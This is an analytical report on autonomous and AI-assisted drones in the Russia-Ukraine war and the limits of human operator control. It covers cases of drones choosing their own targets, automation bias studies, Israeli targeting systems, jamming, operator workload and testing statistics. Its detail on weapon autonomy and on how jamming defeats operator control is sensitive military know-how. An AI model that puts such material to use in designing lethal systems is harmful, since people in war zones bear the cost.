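Guidance very likely helps, even if these figures exaggerate by how much. The Fourth Law says that its module raises the cost of a drone by 10 to 20 per cent. Even if the module only doubled the hit rate, the low end of the company's claim, each hit would cost at least 40 per cent less. But a hit in these figures means only that the drone reached the object its pilot chose, so they don't measure how often pilots chose the wrong vehicle.

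### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers, experts and investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that, once it was close, software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

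Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence for this. The drone was one of about six flying together, and none was transmitting radio signals. Drones of this type, called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas don't prove that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone without a radio can follow a programmed route.

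The contents of the onboard computer, an unencrypted Jetson Orin, are better evidence. Ukrainian officials say they could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate, and that the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates would not need such a list.

But the public has to rely on the Ukrainian officials for information about the code. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its products. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. That drone hit a wall, and the point of impact does not show what the software was aiming at, or whether it had picked an aim point. The deaths may have resulted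 from a steering error.

If the Ukrainian account is right, people sent the drone to a petrol station, and the software did not mistake a civilian place for a military one. Ukraine says Russia began testing such drones in May. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres in these tests. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

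Whether this was an autonomous weapon under the US definition depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, the operators selected it and the software only chose where to strike it, so the drone was semi-autonomous. If each tank was a separate target, the software selected the targets, so the drone was autonomous. The difference would matter if the drone passed a restaurant with a propane tank on its way to the station. A drone limited to the station would fly on, but one that attacked any tank it recognised might attack the restaurant's tank. Either way, the human was out of the loop because the drone had no radio link.

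The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told The New York Times in 2025 that the company had trained software to search for a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank, identify it and hit it without a pilot. The army using the software decides whether to send the drone to a military fuel depot or a petrol station.

### The V2U

Among Russian drones, the V2U is the strongest candidate for one that finds its own targets. In June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was using the V2U in the Sumy region and that the drone searched for and selected targets by itself, according to OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025). If so, people choose at most the area and the classes of target.

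Recovered V2U drones contain a Jetson Orin, a computer powerful enough to run a modern object detector. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports Ukrainian intelligence's finding that the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. According to McAuliffe, the variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had external communications, so nobody could have steered or stopped them after launch.

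The words "no longer" imply that earlier V2Us had some means of communication, so their hardware does not rule out that an operator was watching or even choosing the targets in the strikes of early and mid-2025. The list of parts includes an Intel wireless adapter, but this might serve only to load a mission before take-off.

The claim that the later V2Us choose their own targets is an inference, because a drone with a camera, a computer and no radio could also be flying to a stored picture of one particular bridge. To rule this out, investigators would need to read the software, as they say they did in Zaporizhzhia, or see a V2U without a radio do something that nobody could have programmed in advance, such as hit a lorry that had driven into the area after the launch.

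CSIS's study of Russia cites behaviour seen on the battlefield, including flight under jamming, independent selection of targets, and groups of V2Us that use visual markings to coordinate. An observer on the ground can see the markings and the flight path, but has to infer how the target was selected from what the drone hits. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems about the right level of confidence.

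According to the same study, Russia kept using the system despite civilian casualties. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the same think tank, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone that chose its own targets. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented how those drones chose their targets.

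Assessments of drone autonomy across the war have changed since the V2U appeared. CSIS's study of Ukraine, which uses figures from 2024, found that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. In late 2025, The New York Times had still not identified a drone in the war that automated every step of a mission. CSIS's study of Russia, written four years into the full-scale invasion, reports that fully autonomous weapons have emerged there.

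### Ukraine's tests

Ukraine may have used drones that chose human targets before Russia did. In June 2026, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that in 2024 Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator Mode", with nobody controlling them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, two Russian soldiers died, and Ukraine did not repeat the test.

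This claim rests largely on the word of a man in the industry, given two years after the event. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed. McAuliffe doubts whether the drones selected their targets independently, because they were reportedly preprogrammed.

The software can also be simpler when the order is to destroy everything, because it has to find people and vehicles but doesn't have to tell a soldier from a civilian or a tank from a tractor. Whoever drew the boundary of the area had already made the main decision, and the drones would have had no instruction to spare a villager who had stayed inside it.

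Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses them itself and has no radio link to a pilot. Fedorov was in a good position to know, but McAuliffe notes that he gave no date. Fedorov also said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from these attacks.

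### How common such drones are

McAuliffe finds no reliable count of drones with autonomous functions, but reports of their use suggest that they are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed. Her estimate includes drones that only guide themselves to a target an operator has picked, so drones that also pick their own targets must be rarer.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to CSIS, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By the end of 2025, NORDA Dynamics alone had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules, equal to about 2.5 per cent of the 2024 output. The New York Times reported at that time that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

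The Kyiv Independent, by contrast, calls this sort of terminal guidance "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. The accounts may differ partly because people use the terms differently. A brigade may consider the modules standard equipment even if it fits them to only some of its drones, and a manufacturer may use "AI" for quite simple tracking. Bondar told the newspaper she suspected that much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones was marketing.

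CSIS found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own, and that people still decided whether to attack. The least clear cases since then are drones that strike supply lorries and command posts well behind the front. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert says that AI selects and recognises targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that drone units show publicly. But units choose which videos to publish, so these strikes may not be typical. Irina Terekh, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says in the same article that her company works with a human in the loop or on the loop, and that a person still has to take part at this stage.

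According to another passage in the article, AI cannot yet choose which vehicle to pursue and can only head for whatever best matches the images in its memory. By the US definition, heading for the best match would already count as selecting a target if no operator had picked the vehicle. People who disagree about whether a drone is autonomous may therefore agree about what it does.

Ukrainian manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 that reconnaissance drones can already fly a set route to an area of interest and return by themselves, but that the operator still does the observing, detecting and identifying (*В ОПК розповіли, як дрони-розвідники літатимуть без керування операторами*). Software that detects vehicles in drone video has existed since at least 2017, when Project Maven was first deployed, so the manufacturers' account suggests that armies can be slow to hand over a task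 even after software can do some of it. A reconnaissance drone with a working video link also needs such software less than an attack drone that may lose contact with its pilot in the last 500 metres.

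## What the human operator controls, and what weakens that control

Most attack drones in Ukraine still have an operator, but software has changed what many operators do. It may now find a vehicle in the video and draw a box around it, so the operator decides whether to attack the vehicle instead of searching for it. The operator's control depends on what the video shows, how long they have to study it, and whether a command to call off the attack can still reach the drone.

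### What the operator sees and does

Videos published by Ukraine's Azov 1st Corps show one such display in use near Dobropillia in eastern Ukraine. The German newspaper Bild analysed the footage, and OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) summarises its findings. The software draws green boxes around potential targets and purple ones around targets it has already recognised. When the operator approves an attack with a cursor, the target turns red. The software can follow several objects at once, and the operator can set which kinds to prioritise. A display could also show confidence scores, but the summary doesn't mention any.

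Sometimes a person approves the target before the attack drone takes off. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike in which a reconnaissance drone found a Russian vehicle and a commander ordered the attack. The attack drone started about 20 kilometres away, and its software held the target despite a poor radio link. A drone flying at 30 metres per second needs about 11 minutes to cover that distance. Unless someone keeps watching the vehicle during that time, the original approval means little.

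An operator who decides during the approach has far less time, only 24 seconds in the earlier example of a drone using its full 4K frame. A loitering munition can circle to give its operator longer, but the vehicle may drive away. In 15 seconds, an operator can check the shape in the box and look at what is around it. Calling a neighbouring unit to ask whether the tank is theirs would usually take longer.

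| Question | What the video can show | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a vehicle in the box? | Usually enough, once it fills enough pixels | A closer view |
| Is it the type on the label? | Sometimes, depending on distance and angle | A zoom lens or a second drone |
| Is it a decoy? | Movement, or heat on a thermal camera | Earlier footage of the same object |
| Whose is it? | Rarely, because markings are small | A current map of friendly units |
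| Are civilians nearby? | Only people in the frame and in the open | A wider view and more time |
| Is it still worth attacking? | Part of the answer, such as whether it is burning | Current orders and radio reports |

Connecting the display to other information can answer some of these questions quickly. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian military increasingly requires drones to feed a shared, live picture of the battlefield. If the operator's screen shows up-to-date positions of friendly units, the operator may be able to check ownership in a few seconds.

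Camera quality limits how well both the operator and the software can identify targets. Kateryna Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian drone footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, and that software trained on it can tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian. An operator looking at the same blurred figure may not be able to either, unless she has other information, for example that everyone left the village last year.

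The software may also mark things the operator can't make out. Radio Svoboda's report on AI in the Ukrainian army includes a remark that you may not even see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a box on it. This helps with finding targets, but an operator who approves a box around something she can't see is relying on the software rather than checking it.

In other cases a person can notice what the software misses. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reports that Russian forces have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse recognition software. The stripes probably make a vehicle look more suspicious to a person. But the operator has to be looking at the whole picture to notice the vehicle, and the software's boxes draw attention elsewhere.

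### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that it erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, such as approving an attack on a bus that the software has labelled "tank", from errors of omission, such as overlooking a bus next to the tank because the software drew no box around it.

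In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to such advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

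People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. But even in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 aircraft right, little better than guessing. Someone that unsure may be sensible to change their answer after advice, so these percentages measure reliance on AI better than bias.

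In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer.

The cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

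The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for civilians, but the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets took the adviser's stated reliability into account, changing their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. For civilians the two figures were almost the same.

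Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if the figure covered every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

Rejecting good advice can be deadly, though. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

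The cadets' results suggest but don't prove that training can reduce automation bias, because West Point students differ from other people in many ways besides training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets also sat at a screen for only about 12 minutes and were not under fire, and the study could not test for errors of omission.

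Real software may produce more bias than this experiment did. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more such errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a detector is wrong in 10 of 100 proposals and an alert operator catches 8 of those mistakes, so 2 get through. If an improved detector is wrong in only 2 of 100 proposals, but the operator has stopped looking closely and catches neither, the number of wrong attacks is still 2.

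How the display presents the software's confidence may also matter. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. But overall, participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the uncertain ones.

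An army that copied this arrangement would remove the operator whenever the confidence score was high. That would be a mistake for many targets, because even a well-calibrated score does not show whose vehicle it is.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known dispute over fast approval concerns Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza. Both are headquarters tools, not drones. They search intelligence data and suggest people or buildings to attack. An analyst reviews a file instead of live video but, like a drone operator, has to accept or reject the machine's suggestions.

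Gospel mainly suggests buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said it produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. Israel attacked about half of those 100.

Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines +972 and Local Call that Lavender, a system that lists people, had at one point linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said the military approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of the list and finding it 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men were on it by mistake.

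One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. At that rate, one analyst could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour working days.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, also think the early claim that approvals took seconds was "likely incorrect". In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept.

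The two explanations call for different remedies. If analysts trusted the software too much, training might help. But an analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds because a commander has declared the list good enough is following a policy, which better training would not change. Records of how long each approval took and how often analysts rejected a name could help show what happened.

Software on Israel's Hermes drones also affects what people see. According to internal documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026, it detects and classifies targets and determines whether to pass the information on to commanders or troops. An analyst can reject a target the software sends, but can't easily question what it leaves out.

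### How many drones one person can supervise

Suppose 20 drones each propose one target a minute, and one operator needs 15 seconds to check each target. She can check four a minute. The other 16 have to wait, go unchecked or be given to four more operators.

| Time per check | Checks per operator per minute | Operators needed for 20 proposals a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 20 | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 4 | 5 |
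| 60 seconds | 1 | 20 |

If the proposals wait in a queue, it grows by 16 a minute. After 10 minutes it holds 160, and a new proposal would wait 40 minutes. By then most of the vehicles would have moved and many of the drones would have run out of power.

Five operators would be enough only if the proposals arrived at a perfectly steady rate. When they arrive at random, some come in bunches, and the average wait for an operator with her own queue is:

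average wait = time per check × b ÷ (2 × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of time the operator is busy. If each check takes 15 seconds and she is busy 80 per cent of the time, each proposal waits an average of 30 seconds. At 95 per cent, the average wait is almost two and a half minutes, long enough for a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second to travel about 1.4 kilometres. To keep the wait down to 30 seconds, the brigade would need six or seven operators, each idle a fifth of the time.

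If the drones need approval to attack, they only miss opportunities when nobody checks their proposals. But if they attack unless someone stops them, 16 unchecked proposals in the earlier town example would lead to attacks on about 12 vehicles that were not tanks.

Designers can reduce the load by showing the operator only the four proposals with the highest scores. She then has time to check all four, but she never sees the 16 that the software filtered out. The four may also contain more than their share of mistakes, because a proposal is more likely to be shown if its score is too high.

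Headquarters have already sharply cut the number of people per target. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software, could match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This shows that software can replace much of the searching and paperwork, but not how much time the 20 people spend judging each target.

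### Four pressures to remove the operator

Russia has about three times as much manpower as Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent, so Ukrainian developers hope that software will free pilots for other work. So far, it has mostly made it easier to become a pilot. CSIS reports that soldiers once needed extensive flight training, but can now learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

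This eases the shortage without removing the operator, but it may also weaken her judgement. She can learn to lock a drone onto a box in half an hour, but she needs longer to learn to tell enemy vehicles from her own side's in blurred video, or when to distrust the software. If the West Point cadets did better because of their training, an army that shortens training to get more operators gives up some of that benefit.

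Some targets move too fast for a person to approve an attack in time. A motorcycle travelling at 20 metres per second covers 300 metres during a 15-second check. A Ukrainian officer told NV's *Inside the War* that motorcycles are harder for drone teams to stop than armoured vehicles. There is even less time in the air. An interceptor drone flying at 80 metres per second and an attack drone approaching it at 50 close the last kilometre in less than 8 seconds. Software can adjust for gusts of wind and sudden turns without waiting for a signal to travel to a pilot and back.

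A person can still approve the interception before those last seconds, and may have several minutes to do so if radar has detected the attacker far away. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to automate the steering, but a weaker reason to automate the choice of target.

The number of drones also makes individual control difficult. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of loitering munitions towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them. Giving each one a pilot would require hundreds of pilots and working video links at the same time. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law hopes that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV force "by a factor of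 100", an increase no army could achieve with one pilot per drone.

Jamming is probably the most urgent threat to human control, because it can end that control in the middle of an attack. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* reports that jammers have brought down thousands of drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine developed machine vision partly because so many drones lost their operator's signal before reaching the target.

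A jammer near the target has a large advantage over a distant operator, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If both transmit at the same power, the operator from 10 kilometres away and the jammer from 100 metres, the jamming is 10,000 times stronger than the operator's commands when it reaches the drone. The drone's video travels the other way, to a receiver 10 kilometres from the jammer, so it may still get through after the commands are blocked. The operator could then see a bus pull up beside the target but be unable to call off the attack.

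### Fibre-optic cable and relay drones

Armies can also respond to jamming by protecting the connection. Russia and Ukraine use drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio jammers don't affect them. The operator usually gets a clear picture all the way to impact and can steer away at the last moment.

The drone has to carry its fibre-optic cable, which limits its range and payload. If the cable and reel weigh 100 grams per kilometre, 20 kilometres weigh 2 kilograms, which could otherwise go to explosives or a larger battery. The cable can also snag on trees or break, and it is poorly suited to a munition that circles an area for hours. Fibre prevents jamming of the control link, but each drone still needs its own pilot.

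Relay drones extend a radio link by receiving a signal and sending it on. They are useful even without jamming, because the ground itself blocks radio. Over flat ground, the maximum distance in kilometres for a direct line of sight is roughly:

distance = 3.57 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. If the operator's antenna is 5 metres high and the drone is at 100 metres, they can be up to 44 kilometres apart. But at a distance of 25 kilometres, the drone drops below the horizon when it dives below about 23 metres. Hills and trees would cut the link sooner. A relay drone at 1,000 metres can keep a line of sight to both.

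A relay 1 kilometre from the attack drone also reduces the jammer's advantage in the earlier example from 10,000 to 100, which may still be too much. The relay is another aircraft that somebody has to launch, keep in the air and protect, and if ten drones share it, the enemy can cut off all ten by shooting it down. Each extra link can also fail. If two links each work 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other, the whole connection works 81 per cent of the time.

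Demand for relays is evidently growing. CSIS notes that Ukrainian soldiers can turn an ordinary FPV drone into a relay by changing its equipment, and the Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian company that advertises its drones as repeaters, among other uses.

A person can also make the decision before the link fails. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which an American-designed V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone called the D4, which used them to search for the car. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but its operators did not intervene and it eventually found the car. This method could let a person choose an individual target 100 kilometres away or more. However, the choice would rest on earlier pictures, and without a link nobody could check whether a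 family had since got into the car.

### When control exists in name only

Operators could keep formal control of a drone while exercising less judgement of their own. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is how people use it and over-rely on it, not the technology itself. That seems only partly right, because a jammed link cuts off even a careful operator. But the argument does explain why counting operators is a bad way to measure control.

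Ukraine officially fields no systems that can select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal. But in June 2026 its defence ministry described long-range drones that an operator flies to a designated square on the map, where software takes over. If the target is an air-defence position, the software identifies the launcher or radar and "automatically designates the target", the ministry said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026).

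A human is involved in such a mission and may have chosen the launcher beforehand from reconnaissance photographs. If not, the person chose only the area and the kind of target, and the software chooses which vehicle to strike, which is the most important decision where military and civilian lorries share a road.

Labels for human control can hide this change. CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop because operators can override autonomous functions, but an operator who can only override is human-on-the-loop. Similarly, an expert quoted by UNN expects the operator to remain necessary in the short and medium term, but says the operator can guide a drone to the target's area and let it find and identify the target by itself after contact is lost.

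None of this shows that most approvals are a formality. Sergey Sumlenny, who heads a research centre in Berlin, told Bild that Ukraine was not using fully automatic strikes at that stage because the front was too chaotic and drones might hit friendly equipment. Human approval is a real safeguard if operators regularly prevent such mistakes.

An army could measure how much an operator's judgement adds to the software by mixing 100 known false targets into realistic exercises. An operator who rejects 90 of them at normal working speed adds a great deal, but if she rejects only five, the army is relying almost entirely on the software. A high approval rate proves little, because a good operator should approve nearly everything that a very accurate detector proposes. The test would have to include the usual workload, because an operator who catches 90 false targets with 15 seconds for each may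 catch far fewer with three.

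## Why technical and organisational limits may keep operators for years

An exercise with known false targets would also show when the software no longer needed an operator to correct it. The argument that the software is still years from that point has four premises: models small enough to run on a drone understand too little, while large ones are too slow; ruling out rare errors takes a great many trials; armies adopt new technology slowly; and commanders fear that autonomous drones will attack friendly troops. None of these premises depends on law, so the argument would apply even to an army that ignored the law.

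### Small models are narrow and large ones are slow

The detectors described so far can label a lorry but can't work out why it is parked beside a hospital. A general-purpose model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might be able to. Some of these models accept pictures as well as text, so an engineer could have one judge whether men next to a tank are surrendering.

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study by the AI policy institute GovAI, concludes that general-purpose AI models still lack the ability and speed to do the work of human drone operators. Small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions that a battlefield requires. Large models can take context into account, but nobody has yet shown that they do so reliably when conditions vary, and they are too slow for many of a drone's tasks.

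A large model has to fit in the drone's memory before it can do anything:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 5 gigabytes of memory, one with 100 billion needs 50, and one with a trillion needs 500. The larger version of the Jetson AGX Orin has 64 gigabytes, so the 100-billion-parameter model would only just fit and the trillion-parameter model would not.

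Size also limits speed. A model of this kind writes its answer in small pieces of text, and for each piece the computer has to read the parameters from memory. The Orin reads about 200 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 40 pieces a second with the 5-gigabyte model and 4 with the 50-gigabyte one. An answer of 30 pieces would take at least 0.75 seconds or 7.5 seconds. In 7.5 seconds, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 225 metres. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each piece, which makes them faster but no smaller.)

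Delays can be much longer than this minimum. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) tested a model with 11 billion parameters in simulated flights. On limited hardware, the model took more than 31 seconds on average to respond, and the delays left the drone hovering in loops.

Engineers can partly avoid the problem by dividing the work. In the same simulations, a simple control program kept the drone stable while the large model worked more slowly on ambiguous scenes. A loitering munition circling a parked radar could wait ten seconds for the large model's answer, but one chasing a car could not. *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) puts both jobs into one small model on an Orin, with a fast mode for steering and a slower one that describes the scene and its hazards to an operator. But this model has only 256 million parameters,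 so its speed is little evidence that a model with broad judgement could run as fast.

GovAI estimates that systems as capable as today's best AI won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. This assumes that drone hardware limits stay the same and that models keep becoming more efficient at the current rate. The wait depends heavily on that rate. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the best model needs 800 gigabytes and a drone has room for only 25. Developers would have to halve the model's size five times without making it less capable. That would take about two years if each halving took five months, but five years if each took a year.

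GovAI estimates only when a drone could carry such a model, and warns that the model would still have to get faster and better at a drone's tasks to work there. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the best existing detectors for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, but works at GovAI, so the two studies are not fully independent.

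GovAI therefore advises the US military to keep training and maintaining a large number of drone pilots "for the foreseeable future". It also recommends that the Pentagon test whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making under harsh conditions, and collect data that developers can use to train these systems. GovAI is advising the military to plan for both pilots and rapid progress in autonomy, without forecasting that pilots will be needed for a decade.

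Company policy causes part of the delay. According to GovAI, the leading American AI companies keep their models' parameters private, restrict military uses and may not want copies of their models in combat zones, where an enemy could steal them. A contract could quickly remove some of these obstacles. The best models that anyone can download come from China, so the obstacles hardly slow a country that is willing to use those.

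GovAI expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on a few large, expensive aircraft and on drones that rely on remote computers. The remote computers need a working link to the drone, which could usually also send images to a person. If the link works, jamming is no reason to remove the operator, although a shortage of operators might be. Links can also fail without jamming. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the military analyst Michael Kofman discusses how a slowdown of Starshield, a satellite internet service, grounded Ukrainian drones that strike 50 to 300 kilometres behind the front. An army that has been through this has a strong motive to move the whole decision onto the drone.

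Recent demonstrations suggest that the technical limits are loosening. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that the American company Scout AI planned a mission with a model of more than 100 billion parameters and carried it out with models of about 10 billion on a ground vehicle and its drones. One drone found and blew up an unarmed truck without human intervention during the attack. The company expects at least another year of development before the system is ready for use. Bloj (2026) reports in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass a drone benchmark from Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. This weakens the claim that large models lack the ability to operate drones, but Astra is the kind of model that GovAI says is too big for a drone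 to carry.

A more basic weakness is that a drone can choose a target without broad understanding. The Harpy did so in the 1990s, as did the drone in the Swedish demonstration of January 2026. The limits of general-purpose AI are a reason to keep people for decisions about surrender, civilians and ownership, but a much weaker reason to keep them for picking out a radar in an empty landscape.

### Ruling out rare errors takes many trials

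Suppose the brigade will let its drone choose targets only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its attacks hit the wrong object. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below a limit, testers need enough clean trials that a drone at that limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing them. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a simple approximation:

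upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show a rate of wrong attacks below 1 in 1,000, the brigade needs about 3,000 trials without one. A single wrong attack raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

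A drone that easily meets the standard can still fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, it has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials.

Ordinary testing falls far short of these numbers, as a British project shows. According to *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, the Kyiv news site Izvestia's summary of a Telegraph report, developers built a swarm of eight drones in four months and flew it more than 200 times, including in a simulated attack on targets imitating an armoured column. Even if 200 flights had each included a decision to attack and ended without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate would still be 1.5 per cent, or about 1 in 67. A human operator authorises the attack in that project, so the software doesn't have to meet the stricter standard.

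The calculation also assumes that trial conditions resemble those in war. Three thousand passes over the same field with the same six vehicles are closer to a handful of independent trials than to 3,000. A flight in which the drone encounters nothing it could mistake for a target adds almost no evidence. A result from one landscape may not hold in another; the radar network's accuracy fell from 97 to 23 per cent in unfamiliar scenes.

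New software also weakens the evidence, because an update that fixes one error may introduce another. In an example Steckler gives, developers trained self-driving cars on data from crashes, and the cars then swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often. An army that updates its drones' software every month would have to repeat much of the testing each time, or trust that the update introduced no new errors.

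Some of the most important conditions are the hardest to reproduce in tests. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a research plan for drone computing, notes that testers cannot safely cause extreme weather, sensor failures or enemy attacks during a flight. It recommends simulation but warns that this can hide faults that appear only in physical use. Testers can run simulated missions 3,000 times in a night, but these test the drone only against errors that somebody thought to simulate.

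Testers also cannot rely on the model's output to show when it is uncertain. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), which tested small models on written drone scenarios, cautions that the probabilities these models return are not yet true measures of confidence.

An army at war can collect trials much faster than a test range. Steckler cites a figure of roughly 9,000 drones a day for Ukraine. If one in a hundred carried targeting software that only recorded what it would have attacked, while a pilot made the real decision, the army would have 3,000 recorded decisions in about five weeks, with no added risk. Analysts would then have to establish the right answer for each. At ten minutes each, this would take 500 hours, which a small team could finish in a month.

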